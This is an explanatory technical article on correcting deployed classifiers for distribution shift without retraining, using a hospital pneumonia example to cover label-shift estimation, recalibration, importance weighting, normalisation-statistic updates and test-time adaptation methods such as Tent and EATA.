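# Adapting deployed classifiers to distribution shift without retraining, and what causal analysis adds

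## What changes after deployment and what can be changed without retraining

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by giving each class a probability. Engineers build one by fitting it to labelled examples, and its measured accuracy is a fair predictor of its later accuracy only while new inputs come from the same distribution as those examples. The distribution of inputs often changes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or a bank issues a new type of credit card and the fraud looks different. Researchers call this distribution shift (also dataset shift or domain shift). Engineers can correct for it by collecting new labelled data and retraining. Much of the research on shift concerns cases where nobody can do that in time, so engineers must adjust the existing classifier without retraining it, or use knowledge of how the data arise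 to work out which shifts will leave it accurate.

Suppose a neural network estimates the probability that an emergency patient has pneumonia from the patient's age and the blood-oxygen reading from a finger sensor. Its manufacturer trained it on past patients of hospital A, one in ten of whom had pneumonia. X denotes the two inputs, and Y denotes the label, which is whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution P(X, Y) at hospital A is the source distribution. Hospital B then installs the same network, and P(X, Y) among its patients is the target distribution.

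The example is invented, but *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) starts from a very similar story. A sepsis model that works well at the hospital where it was built fails at a second one. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there and try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training cases that resemble the new inputs. It barely helps, because it corrects for a different kind of shift from the one that occurred. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would get different readings at each, and the right repair is to recalibrate the measurements.

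### How hospital B can differ

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard names for shifts record which factor moved.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose hospital B serves a retirement town. A 75-year-old with an oxygen reading of 91 is just as likely to have pneumonia there as at hospital A, but hospital B sees many more 75-year-olds. The shift would not harm a perfect classifier, because the quantity it estimates has not changed. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) point out in *Shift Happens* that an imperfect one can still get worse. Suppose the network errs on 5% of patients under 65 and on 20% of older ones, because it saw few older patients in training. If a fifth of hospital A's patients are over 65, its error rate there is 8%. If 70% of hospital B's patients are, the error rate nearly doubles, to 15.5%.

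Label shift is a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Suppose hospital B is the district's referral centre for pneumonia, and whether a patient ends up there depends only on whether they have the disease. Perhaps 30% of its patients are ill, but both its ill and its healthy patients look just like their counterparts at hospital A. The network's probabilities are now too low. When it gives a patient a 50% probability of pneumonia, the true probability is about 79%. P(Y|X) has therefore changed here too, but the change follows from the class proportions alone, so label shift is the easiest of these problems to repair once the proportions are known.

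In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes in a way that the class proportions do not explain. For example, hospital B might record pneumonia only when a CT scan confirms it, where hospital A accepted the doctor's judgement, so the same patient with the same inputs could get a different label. Redefining a disease has this effect on a large scale. Butler and colleagues cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction and so changed who counted as a case.

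A new finger sensor that reads three points low also breaks the old relation between reading and disease. Terms for this kind of change vary. Some authors reserve "concept shift" for cases where P(X) stays fixed, and use a separate name for a change in P(X|Y) with constant P(Y). Butler and colleagues call it "anti-causal features shift", while Xiao and Snoek (2024) call it "conditional shift" in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*. In the broad sense, concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), including the one caused by the sensor.

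Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of different kinds of shift more common than not in healthcare. Hospital B, for example, could easily have both older patients and a new sensor. Butler and colleagues also note that many different strategies work well when a shift is weak, because the model needs little adaptation.

### Why hospital B cannot simply retrain

Hospital B bought a finished product and has neither hospital A's records nor the code and machines used to train the network. Heiser and colleagues list this first among their reasons why retraining may not be possible. They also list shifts that recur faster than anyone can retrain. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, gives the example of a robot that names the objects it sees and keeps moving between indoors and outdoors, so the class proportions change each time it goes in or out.

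Sometimes the available data are not in a form that allows retraining. Heiser and colleagues describe a classifier of disease sub-types that moves from country A to country B. Country B's records show how common each sub-type is, but no one there has measured the diagnostic markers that the classifier takes as input. These records are enough to correct the classifier's outputs but not to train a new classifier. Butler and colleagues add that privacy law may prevent retraining, because a retrained model might memorise personal information, and that the place of use may lack the power, memory or time that retraining takes.

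Changes to medical software also face a legal obstacle. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally file a new marketing submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, however small the change is. Moving the alarm threshold of the pneumonia software alters how many cases it misses, so it can require a submission just as full retraining can.

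FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail how manufacturers can get changes to a device authorised in advance, and the August 2025 edition keeps this option. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no further submission. The plan may cover "local adaptations", which differ between clinical sites, if it states which local conditions call for them. It may also cover updates that the software makes automatically, though the FDA considers that these add complexity and suggests limiting their range.

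The agency requires manufacturers to follow their plans closely. In one of its hypothetical examples, a company retrains ventilator software for a subgroup of patients, as its plan allows, but has to evaluate the result against a different reference standard from the plan's. The company therefore needs a new submission.

Other countries are moving the same way, though unevenly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate, acknowledges that traditional review can delay important software updates. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance and having a mechanism to stop any change that fails them. It also warns that some jurisdictions may not accept such plans. Checking a criterion such as "misses no more than 5% of pneumonia cases" requires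 labelled patient data, even when the update itself can be computed without labels.

### From the threshold to the last layer

A manufacturer can change a fair amount without retraining the classifier. The options below run roughly from least to most intrusive.

The decision threshold can be changed without retraining. If the software raises an alarm at a probability of 50%, lowering that to 20% catches more pneumonia but also raises more false alarms. This needs no data if the reason is a new judgment about how bad each kind of error is, for example that a missed case is worse than the designers thought. But reaching a particular miss rate at hospital B requires labelled patients from hospital B. A threshold can also make the software abstain. Davis describes classifiers that pass doubtful cases to a human analyst, tuned for instance to accept at least 80% of cases while making as few errors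 as possible on those. The error rate on the accepted cases comes from a labelled validation set, so a figure from hospital A may not hold at hospital B.

Temperature scaling changes a classifier's probabilities by dividing the raw scores that the network computes just before them by one constant, T. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Fitting T to a new site takes some labelled cases, but not many, because it is a single number. The method never changes the top class, so it can't correct a wrong prediction. Davis repeats a report about a US Air Force target classifier that was right 25% of the time but confident it was right 90% of the time. Temperature scaling could have lowered that confidence to a realistic level, but it would not have improved the accuracy.

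A different rescaling corrects for label shift, and needs only the class proportions at the new site (or unlabelled inputs from which to estimate them). With two classes, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. If the share of pneumonia rises from 10% to 30%, a 50% cut-off on the corrected probabilities is the same as a cut-off of about 21% on the original ones. Neither this correction nor temperature scaling changes which of two patients the network ranks as more likely to be ill. If the shift has made that ranking less accurate, for instance because the new sensor reads low on only some patients, the repair has to change something inside the network.

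Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the numbers passing through them and divide by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. An engineer can recompute these statistics on hospital B's inputs without labels. If the new sensor reads three points low for every patient, subtracting the new mean removes the offset, and later layers receive roughly the same values as at hospital A. But if readings at hospital B are low because more patients are ill, recomputing the mean removes evidence of illness.

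The software can also update a small set of parameters, commonly the scaling factors inside those normalisation layers, by gradient steps on a loss that needs no labels, typically one that penalises unconfident predictions. Most of this work is called test-time adaptation. Xiao and Snoek, who survey more than 400 papers, restrict the term to methods that train only on source data and adapt during use, on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. They list five things these methods adjust: the model's parameters, the inference step, the normalisation, the input itself and, for large models that take text instructions, the prompt. The large majority of the methods address covariate shift, so their results provide little evidence about how they would perform in a hospital with a new definition of the disease.

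The most intrusive change on the list is to refit the last layer, which combines the features from the earlier layers into class scores, while keeping those earlier layers frozen. Refitting needs labelled patients from hospital B, but a last layer that turns 512 features into two class scores has only 1,026 numbers to fit, whereas a large network may have millions. With labels, refitting can even make a feature that counted as evidence for one class count as evidence for the other, but it cannot recover information that the frozen layers discarded.

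### Two worlds with the same inputs

A short proof shows that no method can always find the right correction from unlabelled inputs alone, even though hospital B can collect them without extra effort.

In a simplified case, the input is a single laboratory result, stored as 1 or 0. At hospital A, 1 always means pneumonia and 0 always means no pneumonia. At hospital B, half the stored results are 1s. Its laboratory system may use the same code as hospital A, so that the patients with a 1 are ill, or the reverse code, so that they are healthy. The unlabelled inputs from hospital B and all the data from hospital A are identical in both cases, so any method makes the same predictions in both. Each prediction is right under exactly one of the codes, so a method's accuracies under the two codes add up to 100%. A method that is 95% accurate under one code is 5% accurate under the other, and the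 average for every method is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Someone would hopefully catch a fault as crude as a reversed code, but a milder form of the same problem arises when two more ordinary explanations fit the same inputs. Suppose 10% of hospital A's patients have a low oxygen reading, and these are exactly the patients with pneumonia, while at hospital B 40% of readings are low. Pneumonia may be more common at hospital B, affecting 40% of patients, or it may still affect 10%, with a new sensor giving false low readings for a third of the healthy patients. Without adaptation, the network flags every low reading, which is 100% accurate in the first case and 70% accurate in the second. Flagging nobody is 60% accurate in the first case and 90% in the second, so the better policy depends on which explanation is true, and that cannot be determined from the inputs.

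Heiser and colleagues acknowledge this when they mention shifts for which, without labels from the new setting, there is "no hope" of learning a better model than the original. Adaptation from unlabelled inputs may still work in practice, but only if some assumption about the shift, such as that the sensor is sound, happens to be true at that hospital. The inputs alone cannot confirm that assumption. The hospital could settle the matter by calling whoever buys the sensors, or by confirming the diagnoses of twenty low-reading patients, since all twenty would be ill in one case and about five in the other.

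### Drawing the causes

The phone call supplies causal knowledge, meaning knowledge of how the numbers come about. This knowledge is usually written as a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and some random noise. The pneumonia example needs three equations.

- age = noise₁
- pneumonia = f(age, noise₂)
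- oxygen reading = g(pneumonia, noise₃)

Each equation, together with its noise, is a causal mechanism. As a diagram, the model is three circles in a row, with an arrow from age to pneumonia and another from pneumonia to the oxygen reading. Age is a causal parent of the label, that is, a direct cause of it. The reading is an anticausal feature, an effect of the label, as a symptom is of a disease. The missing arrow matters as well: with nothing running from age straight to the reading, the model implies that among patients with the same diagnosis, age makes no difference to the reading. (A chest physician would probably object, and would then draw the arrow.)

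In the diagram, a square labelled "hospital" represents the move between hospitals, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between A and B. Butler and colleagues use a square because the hospital is an index with no probability distribution of its own. The variables it points to form the shift set.

If the square points only at age, the result is covariate shift, and the old P(Y|X) still holds. If it points at the oxygen reading, as with the new sensor, the old relation between reading and disease no longer holds, but the relation between age and disease does, so a predictor that used only age would still be valid. If it points at pneumonia, as it might after an outbreak or a change in the definition of the disease, the reading still responds to the disease as before, but the old risk at each age is out of date. For a network that takes only the reading as input, an outbreak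 is exactly label shift. If age is also an input, it is only approximately label shift, because the outbreak can change the mix of ages among the ill and the healthy. For larger diagrams, a mechanical test can identify which inputs keep a stable relation to the label.

The shift set can contain a treatment decision instead of the disease or a measuring instrument. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts severe dementia two years ahead, using whether the patient takes the drug donepezil as one input. A clinic with a conservative policy prescribes the drug only once symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there strongly predicts severe dementia. In a clinic that prescribes at the first signs, it is a much weaker predictor. The square therefore points at the prescription. A change in how often the drug appears among the inputs would show that something had changed, but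 not whether it was the patients or the prescribing doctors.

All of this requires knowing enough about the system to draw its causal graph. Butler and colleagues admit that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, but they hold that even basic information, such as whether an input is a cause or an effect of the disease, helps in choosing a strategy.

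## Correcting predictions when class proportions change

In the referral-centre example, where label shift raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 30%, Bayes' rule gives the exact repair for the network's outputs. Let p stand for probabilities at hospital A and q for probabilities at hospital B. For a patient with inputs x and a possible diagnosis y:

- p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)
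- q(y|x) = q(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

Label shift means that q(x|y) equals p(x|y), so this term cancels when we divide the second line by the first:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × [q(y) / p(y)] × [p(x) / q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every diagnosis a given patient might have, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes the need to calculate it. The software multiplies each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results.

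If the network outputs 0.30 for a patient, the product for pneumonia is 0.30 × 0.30/0.10 = 0.90, and the product for no pneumonia is 0.70 × 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.54. Rescaling the two products to sum to 1 gives a corrected pneumonia probability of 0.90/1.44, or about 0.62.

This correction takes a few multiplications per patient and doesn't require access to the network's internals. But it is valid only if the network's probabilities were accurate for hospital A, the new class proportions are accurate, and the shift is label shift.

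Heiser and colleagues offer a weaker correction for a site that knows its class shares but can't be sure what kind of shift has occurred. They transform all the predictions so that their average equals the known share. They prove that this reduces the total loss under any shift, provided that the share is exact and the transformation matches the loss. Adding one constant to every prediction lowers the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) but can raise the log-loss, while multiplying and rescaling can lower the log-loss but raise the Brier score. In their experiments, an approximate share was often good enough. The guarantee covers the total loss over all patients, so a particular patient's probability may still get worse.

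### Estimating the new proportions from unlabelled patients

Hospital B may not know its prevalence, and it can't find it just by counting the patients the network flags. If the network flags 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate), then of every 100 patients at hospital A it flags 8 of the 10 who are ill and 9 of the 90 who are healthy, a total of 17 when only 10 are ill.

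At hospital B the network flags 31% of patients. Whether it flags someone depends only on the inputs, and under label shift the inputs of ill and healthy patients keep their old distributions, so both rates carry over. If π is the prevalence at hospital B, then

0.31 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), and so π = (0.31 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.30.

Epidemiologists were correcting screening tests this way in the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, independently developed the same idea for modern classifiers with many classes. They consider the assumption reasonable in diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In their motivating example, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia when a classifier goes into service in August, and by January it labels 5% of patients positive.

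With several classes, the two rates become a confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier predicts class i when the truth is class j. Multiplying this matrix by the unknown class shares gives the frequencies of the predictions, so multiplying those frequencies by the matrix's inverse recovers the shares. This works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, but every class present at the new site must have appeared in the source data, and the matrix must have an inverse. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general condition behind that last requirement: the input distributions of the classes must be linearly independent. If viral and bacterial pneumonia produced the same distribution of inputs, for example, no amount of data would reveal how many patients had each.

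The estimate becomes unreliable well before the matrix stops being invertible. Among 200 patients, chance moves the share flagged by about 3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 − 0.1 turns that into an error of about 5 points in the prevalence, which a hospital could tolerate. For a weak network that flags 35% of the ill and 25% of the healthy, the denominator is only 0.1, and the same sampling noise becomes an error of about 32 points. Lipton and colleagues' general bound on the squared error contains the factor 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples the bound. The value of σ is close to zero when the matrix is nearly singular, which happens when the classifier can barely tell some classes apart.

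The inversion can return a negative share. If the network flagged only 5% of patients at hospital B, the formula would give a prevalence of −7%. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, report that such results are common in practice. Older methods clipped them to the range from 0 to 100%. Sipka and colleagues instead search among the valid shares for the ones that make the observed predictions most likely, which avoids inverting the matrix.

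The other classic estimator uses the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published it in 2002 as an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating hidden quantities by repeated guessing. It has three steps:

1. Take hospital A's class shares as a first guess at hospital B's.
2. Correct every patient's output with the formula above, using the current guess.
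3. Average the corrected outputs. The average is the new guess, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until it stops moving.

Suppose for simplicity that the network has only two possible outputs, 47% for flagged patients and 2.4% for everyone else, and that these are the true frequencies of pneumonia in those groups at hospital A. If 31% of hospital B's patients are flagged, the guess rises from 10% to 16%, then 22%, 25% and 28%, and settles at 30%.

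### Why the outputs must be calibrated first

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this procedure as maximum likelihood with the classifier's outputs substituted for the true p(y|x). The substitution is safe only if the classifier is calibrated on the source distribution, so that, for example, 47% of patients given a 47% probability of illness are ill. If the network is overconfident and gives flagged patients a probability of 80%, EM settles at a prevalence of 38%. The confusion-matrix estimate stays at 30% because it uses only the flags.

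Temperature scaling is often inadequate because its single constant can't correct a network's bias towards a particular class. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) therefore added a constant for each class and called the result bias-corrected temperature scaling. Vector scaling uses both a constant and a multiplier for each class. Both methods need labelled source data held out from the network's training.

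Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) show how much this matters in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and drew 50 random sets of class shares for each strength of shift. Under the strongest shift, a typical draw had one class at 44% and several near zero. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios q(y)/p(y), in thousandths, with 4,000 labelled validation images. The confusion-matrix column is for a version that pulls the ratios towards 1 to stabilise them. The last column is for Zhang and colleagues' method, which counts the confident predictions first and then works through the doubtful ones, correcting each with the shares counted so far.

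| Recalibration | EM | Confusion matrix | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 2.60 | 9.41 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.04 | 2.70 | 5.39 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 2.81 | 2.78 | 2.39 |
| Vector scaling | 1.03 | 2.81 | 0.96 |

Counting predictions without any correction had an error of 49.6. Recalibration alone took EM from four times worse than the confusion matrix to almost three times better. But the ranking depends on having enough data and a large enough shift. With the mildest shift in the results table and only 1,000 validation images, plain counting had the lowest error, at 1.41, compared with 4.25 for EM with vector scaling. A hospital with few labelled cases and a prevalence that has hardly changed may do better not to correct its estimate.

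Recalibration doesn't always fix EM's errors either. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) compared the estimators on ten tabular datasets, using test samples whose share of positives ranged from 0 to 100%. On a dataset of spam e-mails, EM and a confusion-matrix method that averages probabilities were both off by 1.5 percentage points on average when the classifier was logistic regression, whose probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated. With naive Bayes, which is known for poor calibration, the confusion-matrix method was off by 2.4 points and EM by 11.9, no better than counting the predicted positives. Recalibrating naive Bayes with bias-corrected temperature scaling left EM's error at 11.9 points.

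Good estimates of class shares do not guarantee much better decisions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to their classifiers' outputs, accuracy rose slightly under the strongest shift, but average recall (the fraction of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over the classes) fell significantly. Under weaker shifts, accuracy did not change significantly. They conclude that current methods for adapting to new class shares are not consistently effective.

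It seems a little unfair to fault the formula for making the classifier miss more cases of rare classes. The formula reduces total errors by lowering the probability of classes that have become rare, and these extra misses are a result. A hospital that is especially concerned about missing a rare disease should correct the probabilities and then lower the alarm threshold for that disease. Accuracy can also improve more than it did on CIFAR-10. Sipka and colleagues report increases of 1.1% for a classifier trained on images collected from the web and 3.4% for one that identifies plant species.

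### When something other than prevalence has changed

Now suppose the network reads chest scans and 10% of patients have pneumonia at both hospitals. Hospital B has a new scanner, and on its images the network flags 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%. It still flags 80% of patients with pneumonia, so it flags 8% + 18% = 26% of all patients. With the old rates, the confusion-matrix formula gives a prevalence of (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 23%.

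The correction then makes the predictions worse. At hospital A, 47% of flagged patients were ill, but at hospital B only 31% are, because there are more false alarms. The software should therefore lower its probabilities. Because it uses a prevalence of 23%, it raises them instead, and a flagged patient's predicted probability of illness goes from 47% to 70%.

The calculation can't reveal this, because any share of flags between 10% and 80% corresponds to some possible prevalence, and 23% is believable. The full distribution of the network's scores holds more information. Under label shift, the distribution at hospital B must be a mixture of the distributions for ill and healthy patients at hospital A. Some of the estimators in Moreo's comparison work by fitting that mixture, and a bad fit would be a reason to doubt that only the prevalence changed. A good fit would not rule out an effect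 from the scanner, and distinguishing the kinds of shift requires separate tests.

### Letting a few features change as well

Pure label shift is a strong assumption even for an outbreak, which may affect old people more than young people. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) proposed a weaker assumption, called sparse joint shift, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. It allows the label and a few features to change together in any way, but the remaining features must keep the same distribution among cases with the same label and the same values of the shifted features. In the pneumonia example, the prevalence at each age and the mix of ages may both change, but 75-year-olds with pneumonia must have the same distribution of oxygen readings at both hospitals.

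Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, derived the matching correction. It uses the label-shift formula but computes the ratio q(y)/p(y) among patients with the same values of the shifted features. Suppose an outbreak raises the prevalence among over-65s from 20% to 50% but doesn't change it among younger patients. An output of 0.30 then becomes 0.63 for a 75-year-old and stays at 0.30 for a 40-year-old.

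Chen and colleagues find the new ratios without labels by looking for weights that depend only on the label and a few features, and that make the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. They tested this by simulating a new variant with records of COVID-19 tests. In the source data, 40% of both young and old people tested positive. In the target data, 50% of the young and 80% of the old did. The classifier's accuracy differed by 15.5 percentage points between the source and target data, and their method estimated the difference at 16.7 points. Lipton and colleagues' estimator, which assumes label shift, gave 26.3 points, and a method that assumes covariate shift gave 1.6.

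That test favors the method because the simulated shift was exactly the kind it assumes. On real differences between US states and between years, the advantage is smaller but mostly remains. For employment data split by state, the two versions of Chen and colleagues' method misjudged the change in accuracy by 2.9 and 3.0 points, while both rivals misjudged it by 5.2. For insurance data split by year, one version was off by 1.7 points and the other by 2.2, slightly worse than the label-shift method's 2.1.

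Chen and colleagues found their method slightly worse than the label-shift estimator when only the labels had shifted, and its errors tended to grow as more features shifted. If every feature may shift, the target inputs no longer determine the labels at all. The unshifted features must contain enough information about the label to determine the rest. With only two inputs, age and oxygen reading, the guarantee fails unless someone knows which has shifted, because an outbreak among the old and a faulty sensor could produce the same inputs. Tasche also points out inconsistencies in the original estimation algorithms that could hinder the search for the best solution.

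### Importance weighting under covariate shift

A classifier that already gives the true P(Y|X) needs no correction under covariate shift. For any other classifier, importance weighting can estimate performance at the new site from labelled source cases. It weights each case in proportion to q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is how common the case's inputs are at the new site and p(x) is how common they are at the source.

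In the retirement-town example, 70% of hospital B's patients are over 65, compared with 20% of hospital A's. Each older patient in hospital A's records therefore gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each younger one a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. With these weights, the network's error rate on hospital A's records is 15.5%, which equals its true error rate at hospital B. Calculating it requires no diagnoses from hospital B. Fitting a temperature to the weighted records can also recalibrate the network.

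With images or long records, the ratio can't be read off a table, so one common solution is to train a second classifier to tell the two sites' inputs apart and calculate the weights from its probabilities. Weighting also wastes data. In this mild example, 1,000 labelled records are as informative as about 390 unweighted ones, because the older fifth carries most of the weight. If hospital A never saw a patient over 90, it has no records to weight for that group.

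Moreo tested two recalibration methods based on importance weights, CPCS and TransCal, on classifiers that judge whether a review is favourable. He trained the classifiers on one of three collections (two of film reviews and one of business reviews from Yelp) and tested them on data with a growing share of reviews from another. Overall, the two methods did no better than Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to labelled source data and ignores the shift. But they consistently beat it when the classifier was trained on business reviews and tested on film reviews, one of the larger changes of subject in the study. The weights may therefore help mainly when the inputs have changed a lot.

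TransCal did much better at estimating class shares. Averaging its recalibrated probabilities gave the best estimates of the share of favourable reviews under covariate shift, where EM and the confusion-matrix method did worse than simple counting. Under label shift, the same procedure had the worst average rank of thirteen methods. Moreo found this reversal across most of the methods he compared. The main exception used changes in a classifier's average confidence to predict changes in its accuracy, and derived the class shares from those predictions. It ranked fairly high under both kinds of shift, although estimators designed for label shift were still clearly better in that setting.

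## Updating a classifier from unlabelled inputs

If a new scanner has made a network worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones, fixing the problem requires changing the network's internals. Test-time adaptation tries to do this using only the incoming scans. Researchers developed most of the methods on photographs. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage (noise, blur, fog, JPEG compression and so on) at five severities to 50,000 images from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection. The damage changes how an image looks but not what it shows, so researchers class it as covariate shift.

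### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

A batch-normalisation layer treats each of its features separately. It turns a feature's value x into

x′ = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training data, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recomputes μ and σ on the new inputs and leaves everything else alone.

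Suppose the feature is just the blood-oxygen reading, with a mean of 94 and a standard deviation of 4 at hospital A, and that γ is 1 and β is 0. For a patient with a reading of 90, the layer outputs −1. Hospital B's sensor reads three points low, so the same patient has a reading of 87 there, and the layer outputs (87 − 94)/4 = −1.75, which the later layers associate with a sicker person. Once the layer uses hospital B's mean of 91, it outputs (87 − 91)/4 = −1 again.

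A mean taken over a handful of patients is noisy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend the old and new statistics:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ(source) + n/(N + n) × μ(new)

They blend the variance in the same way. n is the number of new inputs, and N is the number of inputs the old statistics count for. With N = 16 and eight patients whose readings average 91, the blended mean is 93. The patient above then gets a value of −1.5, which corrects a third of the error.

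On ImageNet-C, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 39.2% to 48.6% using batches of eight images, and to 50.7% using all the images with the same damage. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached 48.7% with about 32 images. But Schneider and colleagues found no benefit for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest of these got slightly worse.

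Now suppose hospital B's sensor is sound but 40% of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% at hospital A. If healthy patients average 95 and ill ones 85, the mean again falls from 94 to 91, and the standard deviation rises from 4 to about 5.6. An average ill patient's reading is normalised to −2.25 with the old statistics but to about −1.1 with the new ones, so the later layers receive roughly the same input as they would for a hospital A patient with a reading of 90.

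*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this class imbalance as one of three conditions that make the statistics unreliable. The others are very small batches and batches that mix several kinds of shift. If a batch contains scans from two new scanners, for instance, the shared mean fits neither.

Recomputing statistics also requires a network that stores them. Many newer image networks are transformers, which use layer normalisation. These layers compute the mean and standard deviation across the features of a single input, so they have no source statistics to replace, as Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. Engineers can still adjust the γ and β that each layer has for each feature.

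### Making the predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed adjusting the scales and shifts as well as the statistics, and many later methods are repairs to theirs. Since Tent has no labels to learn from, it lowers the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the classes c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions tend to be more accurate. On damaged images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier damage raised both the entropy and the loss.

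Tent processes each batch as follows:

1. The network processes the inputs, and each normalisation layer computes its mean and standard deviation from this batch.
2. The network outputs its predictions.
3. The software calculates how the average entropy would change with each γ and β, and moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The update changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters in the networks that Wang and colleagues used. Because the update comes after the predictions, it affects only the next batch.

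The two-class case shows what such a step does. Let z be the network's score for pneumonia, so that the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the entropy with respect to the score is

dH/dz = −z × p × (1 − p)

To lower the entropy, the score must rise if it is positive and fall if it is negative. The probability therefore moves away from 50%, towards whichever diagnosis already has the higher probability. The formula does not include the true diagnosis, so a step of size 1 on the score takes a patient from 60% to 62% whether or not they have pneumonia.

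Tent can change the network's decisions as well as making it more confident, because all inputs share the same scales and shifts. Adjusting these to make some predictions more confident can therefore change doubtful ones. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to every patient's score, and the three patients in a batch have pneumonia probabilities of 90%, 80% and 45%. Raising the shift lowers the entropy of the first two predictions by more than it initially raises the entropy of the third, so Tent raises it. After two steps of size 1, the third patient's probability has risen from 45% to 51%, and the network now diagnoses pneumonia.

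This step corrects an error if the new scanner had lowered everyone's score, but introduces one if the third patient is healthy. Further steps push all three scores towards 100%, because all three predictions now become more certain as the shift increases. Wang and colleagues update on whole batches because the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving the top class all the probability. A batch makes that harder, but a network that gives every input the same class with certainty still has zero entropy, and some networks do collapse to this state.

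Tent's results depend on how accurate the network was to begin with, because making predictions more confident is unlikely to help when most of them are wrong. On ImageNet-C, Tent reached an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers, it reduced the error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it raised the error on house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%.

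### Leaving out doubtful inputs

One remedy is to learn only from inputs the network is fairly sure about. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried Tent on different portions of a noisy test set and found that low-entropy images produced most of the improvement, while images with very high entropy could make the network worse. Their method, EATA, skips every input whose entropy exceeds 0.4 × log C, where C is the number of classes, and gives more weight to the remaining inputs when the network is more confident about them. With two classes, EATA uses an input only if the predicted probability is above about 92% or below about 8%, so it would have skipped all three patients in the batch above.

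On images with the severest noise, the filter reduced Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7% and needed gradients for only 26,694 of the 50,000 images. A second filter skips inputs whose outputs closely resemble the running average of earlier ones, since the network would learn little from them. Adding it cut the number of images needing gradients to 19,121 and the error to 65.0%. Running time fell only from 113 seconds with Tent to 102 with EATA, partly because the software had to put the selected images through the network twice.

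Confident mistakes pass the entropy filter and even receive more weight than less confident predictions. Some later methods therefore use other evidence to judge whether a prediction is reliable. DeYO, included in the survey by Maharana and colleagues, compares the network's predictions for an image before and after altering it, and uses the difference to select inputs.

Niu and colleagues (2023) address mistakes that get past the filter. Using networks without batch normalisation made adaptation more stable, but entropy minimisation still collapsed under severe noise. As a network began to assign every image to one class, its gradients suddenly grew and then dropped almost to zero. Skipping inputs with large gradients would address this directly, but normal gradient size varies so much between networks and shifts that no single cut-off works. An entropy cut-off is easier to set and removes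 many, but not all, of these inputs.

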